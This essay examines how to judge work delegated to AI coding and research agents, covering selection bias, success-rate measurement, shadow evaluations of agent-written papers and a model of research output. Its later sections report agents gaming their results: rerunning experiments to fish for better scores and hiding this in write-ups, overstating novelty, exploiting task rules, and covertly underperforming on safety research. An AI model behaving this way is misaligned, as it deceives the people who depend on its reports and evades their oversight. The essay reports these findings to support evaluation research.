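In ordinary projects, people choose which tasks to give an agent, and these differ from the tasks they do themselves. The developers in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* tended to use Claude Code for refactoring, documentation and tests. Help Net Security reports that agents' pull requests were most often new features when one person handled them, and fixes when several people did.

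Suppose 1% of documentation changes and 5% of new features need a later fix, whoever writes them. If 70% of agents' changes and 30% of people's are features, and the rest are documentation, the overall rates are 3.8% for agents and 2.2% for people. That ratio of 1.7 is slightly higher than the 1.62 measured in *Who Finishes the Job?*, even though the agents are no worse than the people. If the shares were reversed, equally careful agents would have a much lower overall rate than people, and that study's ratio would understate how much worse agents are on the same work.

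Comparing work within the same project, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did, removes differences between projects but not between tasks. Comparing firms over time avoids some of this problem by counting everyone's work together, but only if adoption doesn't change the work a firm takes on. Chen and Stratton's *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?* found that earlier AI assistants raised the share of tasks suited to AI by only one percentage point, from 54%. That is mildly reassuring, though they warn that agents may have quite different effects.

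Choosing the right work for the agent is also the skill an evaluator wants to measure. A developer who delegates only what the agent does well will have few later fixes in the agent's code, and if she keeps the hardest jobs, she may have many in her own. Comparing the two rates would make the agent look better than the developer, even though its low rate is partly due to her choice of tasks. To judge whether she delegated the right work, an evaluator needs to know how often the delegated jobs would have failed if she had done them herself.

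Random assignment would answer that, but it would be expensive. Researchers would need to follow about 5,100 tasks to detect a difference as small as 3.7% versus 2.3% with the usual reliability. At two hours per task and the \$150 an hour that METR's early-2025 trial paid, that would cost about \$1.5 million. If the fix rates were the same, following up the 246 issues from that trial for a month would turn up four or five fixes in one group and about three in the other.

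## What changes when the delegated task is research?

Software can usually be checked against something, such as a test, a maintainer's standards or a customer's complaint about a wrong total. In research, nobody knows the right answer until the work is over, and sometimes it remains unknown afterward.

Suppose the shop developer asks an agent whether a new checkout page has lowered sales. Partway through, the agent notices that sales on phones began falling a week before the page changed, so the useful question is now what went wrong on phones. Scoring the agent against the original request would penalise it for changing direction, even though it was right to do so. But if the evaluator lets the goal shift, they need some other way to tell a sensible change of direction from drift.

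Or the agent may report that the page made no difference, which can be a valuable answer only if the test could have detected one. Suppose 5% of visitors buy something on the old page and 4.5% on the new one. If the shop showed each page to 2,000 visitors, a standard significance test would miss the drop almost nine times in ten. With 60,000 visitors per page, it would detect the drop about 98% of the time. "No significant difference" is therefore weak evidence against a drop of this size after the small test and strong evidence after the large one, but a rubric that scores only the conclusion would give both reports the same score.

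Checking is also slower. To be sure that the agent chose the right orders, dates and comparison, the developer may have to repeat much of the analysis. By the cost formula, delegating can't save time if briefing and review together take at least as long as doing the work by hand, even if the agent is always right. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight cases in which agents updated ageing scientific programs. In these cases, much of the work moved from writing code to verifying the results.

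### What a 46% success rate counts

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents completed, without human intervention, the tasks that the company's researchers gave them. The figures in the table come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time the task would take a person | March | October |
|---|---|---|
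| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

In an earlier report, published in September under the same main title, OpenAI explained that it judged success by having an AI agent classify the outcome of each task. The analysis covered only tasks whose outcome the agent could establish. The November comparison used an updated method, so some details may differ.

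Leaving out uncertain outcomes can make a published success rate misleading. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, 30 have uncertain outcomes, and the agents succeed on 32 of the other 70. The published rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The hardest tasks to classify are probably the more open-ended ones, so the published rate may mostly describe work that is easy to check.

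The unaided rate also leaves out successes that needed a little help. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. A researcher who corrected the agent once and saved an afternoon was right to delegate, but her task would not count towards the unaided rate.

A larger problem for judging delegation is that the success rate covers only the tasks people chose to hand over. Suppose a researcher has 100 three-hour tasks, and an agent could complete 70 of them. If she delegates all 100, its success rate is 70%. If she under-delegates, handing over only the 20 easiest, and it completes 19, the rate is 95%, even though she kept 51 tasks the agent could have done. EconoTimes notes OpenAI's own warning that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the rise in the rate since March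 does not measure improvement in the agents alone. The rise would understate that improvement if the assigned tasks became harder and overstate it if they became easier.

A low success rate doesn't show over-delegation either. Suppose a piece of serving code would take a researcher three hours to write, the agent gets it right 25% of the time, and she rewrites it from scratch when it fails. With 10 minutes of briefing and a reliable 15-minute check, delegating takes 160 minutes on average, compared with 180 by hand. With a 45-minute check it takes 190, so she should write the code herself. Monitoring could be the riskier task to delegate despite its 79% success rate, if some of the failures are training runs that go wrong unnoticed overnight.

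The cost formula counts only the person's time, which is no longer a safe simplification for heavy users of agents. OpenAI valued its median researcher's agent use in October at \$2,400 a day at list prices, and use at the 90th percentile at \$23,000. At the \$150 an hour that METR's early-2025 trial paid, \$2,400 would pay for 16 hours of a person's work. OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price to run its own models, and its researchers' time costs more than \$150 an hour, but an outside team paying list prices would have to include the cost of the agents.

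Asked a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher at OpenAI said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents. This answer can reflect benefits that a success rate doesn't measure, but it depends on the researcher's guess about how their work would go without agents. Developers in the early-2025 trial misjudged how AI affected their own speed.

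The September report also sorted agents' output by type of research work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weak evidence that people still decide what to study, because the analysis counted tokens, and a plan takes far fewer of them than the code that carries it out. Planning would be a small share even if researchers delegated all of it.

### Handing over a whole project

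Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone delegates an entire research project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They found two groups that had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made them public. One paper was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for tables was built to handle.

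In what Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, an agent received each paper's central question without its methods or findings. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, \$3,000 of model usage, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. This closely resembles real delegation, because people hand over a question they care about and judge what comes back.

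The agents did all the engineering themselves. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues intervened to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators they surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents began with hypotheses close to the authors' early ideas, then dropped them after small experiments on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

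The agents' negative results had the same weakness as the 2,000-visitor test. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that helped, and concluded that no such signal would. One of the paper's original authors called this "a huge leap". An AI reviewer had already pointed out that six hand-designed statistics could not support the conclusion. The agents generally responded to such criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, without rethinking the data or the method.

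The agents had access to much of the criticism an expert would have given, but the AI reviews listed the serious faults alongside many minor ones. Kirgis and colleagues also can't say how reliable those reviews were. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but since both final papers were bad, a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

The researchers who graded the papers knew that an AI had written them and had already chosen their own approach to each question, so they may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers. Two papers are a very small sample. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own coding agent, failed in similar ways when it repeated one of the projects, which makes it less likely that one model or one piece of software caused the failures.

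Blind review would remove the authors' bias, but it is unreliable too. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues report that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Researchers can also easily generate many papers and report only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting 20 would give an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

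Parts of a research project may be worth delegating even if the agent's paper is rejected. A rejection, like an all-or-nothing score for software, does not reflect the useful parts of the work. Both sets of authors were impressed by the agents' literature reviews, and each found at least a minor result that interested them. A researcher might do well to choose the data and decide when a question is settled, while the agent searches the literature and builds the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues delegated each project whole, so they have no estimate of how much time this division would save. Their method would be expensive to extend, because grading each paper takes an expert days.

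### When the goal is a number

Some research has a measurable target, which makes the result easier to score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that refines a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI measured how much the agents' techniques improved on a strong existing method, then compared that with the improvement from a recent human-developed technique that the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

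By a generous measure, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared runs of similar length and excluded improvements that broke the task's terms, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

The agents' write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. Suppose, for example, that a useless technique scores 50 on average, the same as the existing method, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. The best of ten runs will average about 53. If the human technique scores 60, the useless one, judged by that run, will seem to achieve about 30% of the human technique's gain.

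Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left them out. Both also presented their techniques as newer than they were and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Anyone who delegated this project and read only the write-up would have thought it had largely succeeded. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the research carefully, which reduces the value of delegating it.

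Kirgis and colleagues found no such misrepresentation. Their agents started with more attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence was poor. The two studies mostly used different models, which may explain the difference, but the kind of target may matter too. Rerunning an experiment can raise a score by luck, but it is much less likely to persuade an expert that a question is interesting.

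Even a real success can take a lot of work to verify. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Anthropic's Fable model cut the time needed to train a small image classifier to 1.828 seconds, 7.6% less than the previous best of 1.98. Some of its other apparent gains came from exploiting the rules, and people had to do substantial regrading to tell them apart from the real ones. Agents can also hold back. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so.

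Newer models did better on Epoch AI's test, but their training data had probably included the human technique. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that technique, but did not mention this in its account of the work. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several negative experiments. Neither model matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out a known idea as well as thinking of a new one.

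Such tests can also become less informative once a paper is public, because later models may learn its answer in training. A higher score could then mean better research ability or better recall. One of the two papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study is already public. A test of ordinary work avoids part of this problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

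### From lines of code to research output

Another way to judge delegated research is to start from what a whole organisation produces, as Kwa did when he converted Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code into a 2.8-fold rise in research. He starts with a standard economic model in which research output $Y$ depends on the amount of code $q_c$ and the amount of everything else $q_o$, such as thinking, writing and interpreting experiments:

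$$Y = q_c^{\,\beta}\; q_o^{\,1-\beta}$$

If code output rises by a factor of $M$ and everything else stays the same, research output rises by a factor of $M^\beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI. With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, research output rises by a factor of 2.83.

This version assumes that researchers still spend half their time on code. They might spend less if coding has become so quick that other work is the bottleneck, or more if extra code can replace some of that other work. Kwa therefore tries a more general model that allows for both. Code output is coding speed multiplied by time spent coding, so an eightfold rise could come from several combinations of the two.

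| Share of time now spent on code | Implied speed-up in coding | Estimated rise in research output |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 23.3× | 2.75× |
| 32% | 12.5× | 2.80× |
| 50% | 8.0× | 2.83× |
| 70% | 5.7× | 2.86× |
| 83% | 4.8× | 2.91× |

In the top row, researchers write code 23 times as fast and spend the time they save on other work. In the bottom row, they code less than five times as fast but do it for most of the day. The final estimate is nearly the same in both rows. Kwa calls this a mathematical coincidence, because it happens only when code output has risen by a factor close to $e^2$, or about 7.4.

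The estimate is less secure than it looks in the table, because every row uses $\beta = 0.5$. Kwa chose that value because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it. In the simple formula, $\beta = 0.3$ gives a rise of 1.9 times, and $\beta = 0.7$ gives 4.3 times. The estimate therefore depends far more on how much time researchers spent on code before AI than on how they spend their time now.

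The estimate also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, Kwa's model gives a 2.3- to 2.7-fold rise in research output. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, which is his rough central estimate from the early-2025 trial, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and research output rises only 1.8- to 2.1-fold. His best guess is about 2.5-fold, which he presents as his opinion, and others at METR disagree.

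When each researcher produces more, research speeds up by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. Under one estimate that Kwa cites, the pace of research rises with researchers' output to the power of 0.55 if computing power stays the same. A 2.83-fold rise in output would then make research about 1.77 times as fast. That may explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling its pace of progress.

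Better data exist, but outsiders can see little of them. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. Even with access, METR found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

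Kwa's models, like his argument about barely useful code, assume that researchers divide their time well. If researchers delegate work they should have kept, the models still count the extra code as a gain. He lists poor use of time as one of three plausible reasons the true rise could be less than twofold. Because his estimate assumes good choices, it isn't evidence that researchers delegated the right work.
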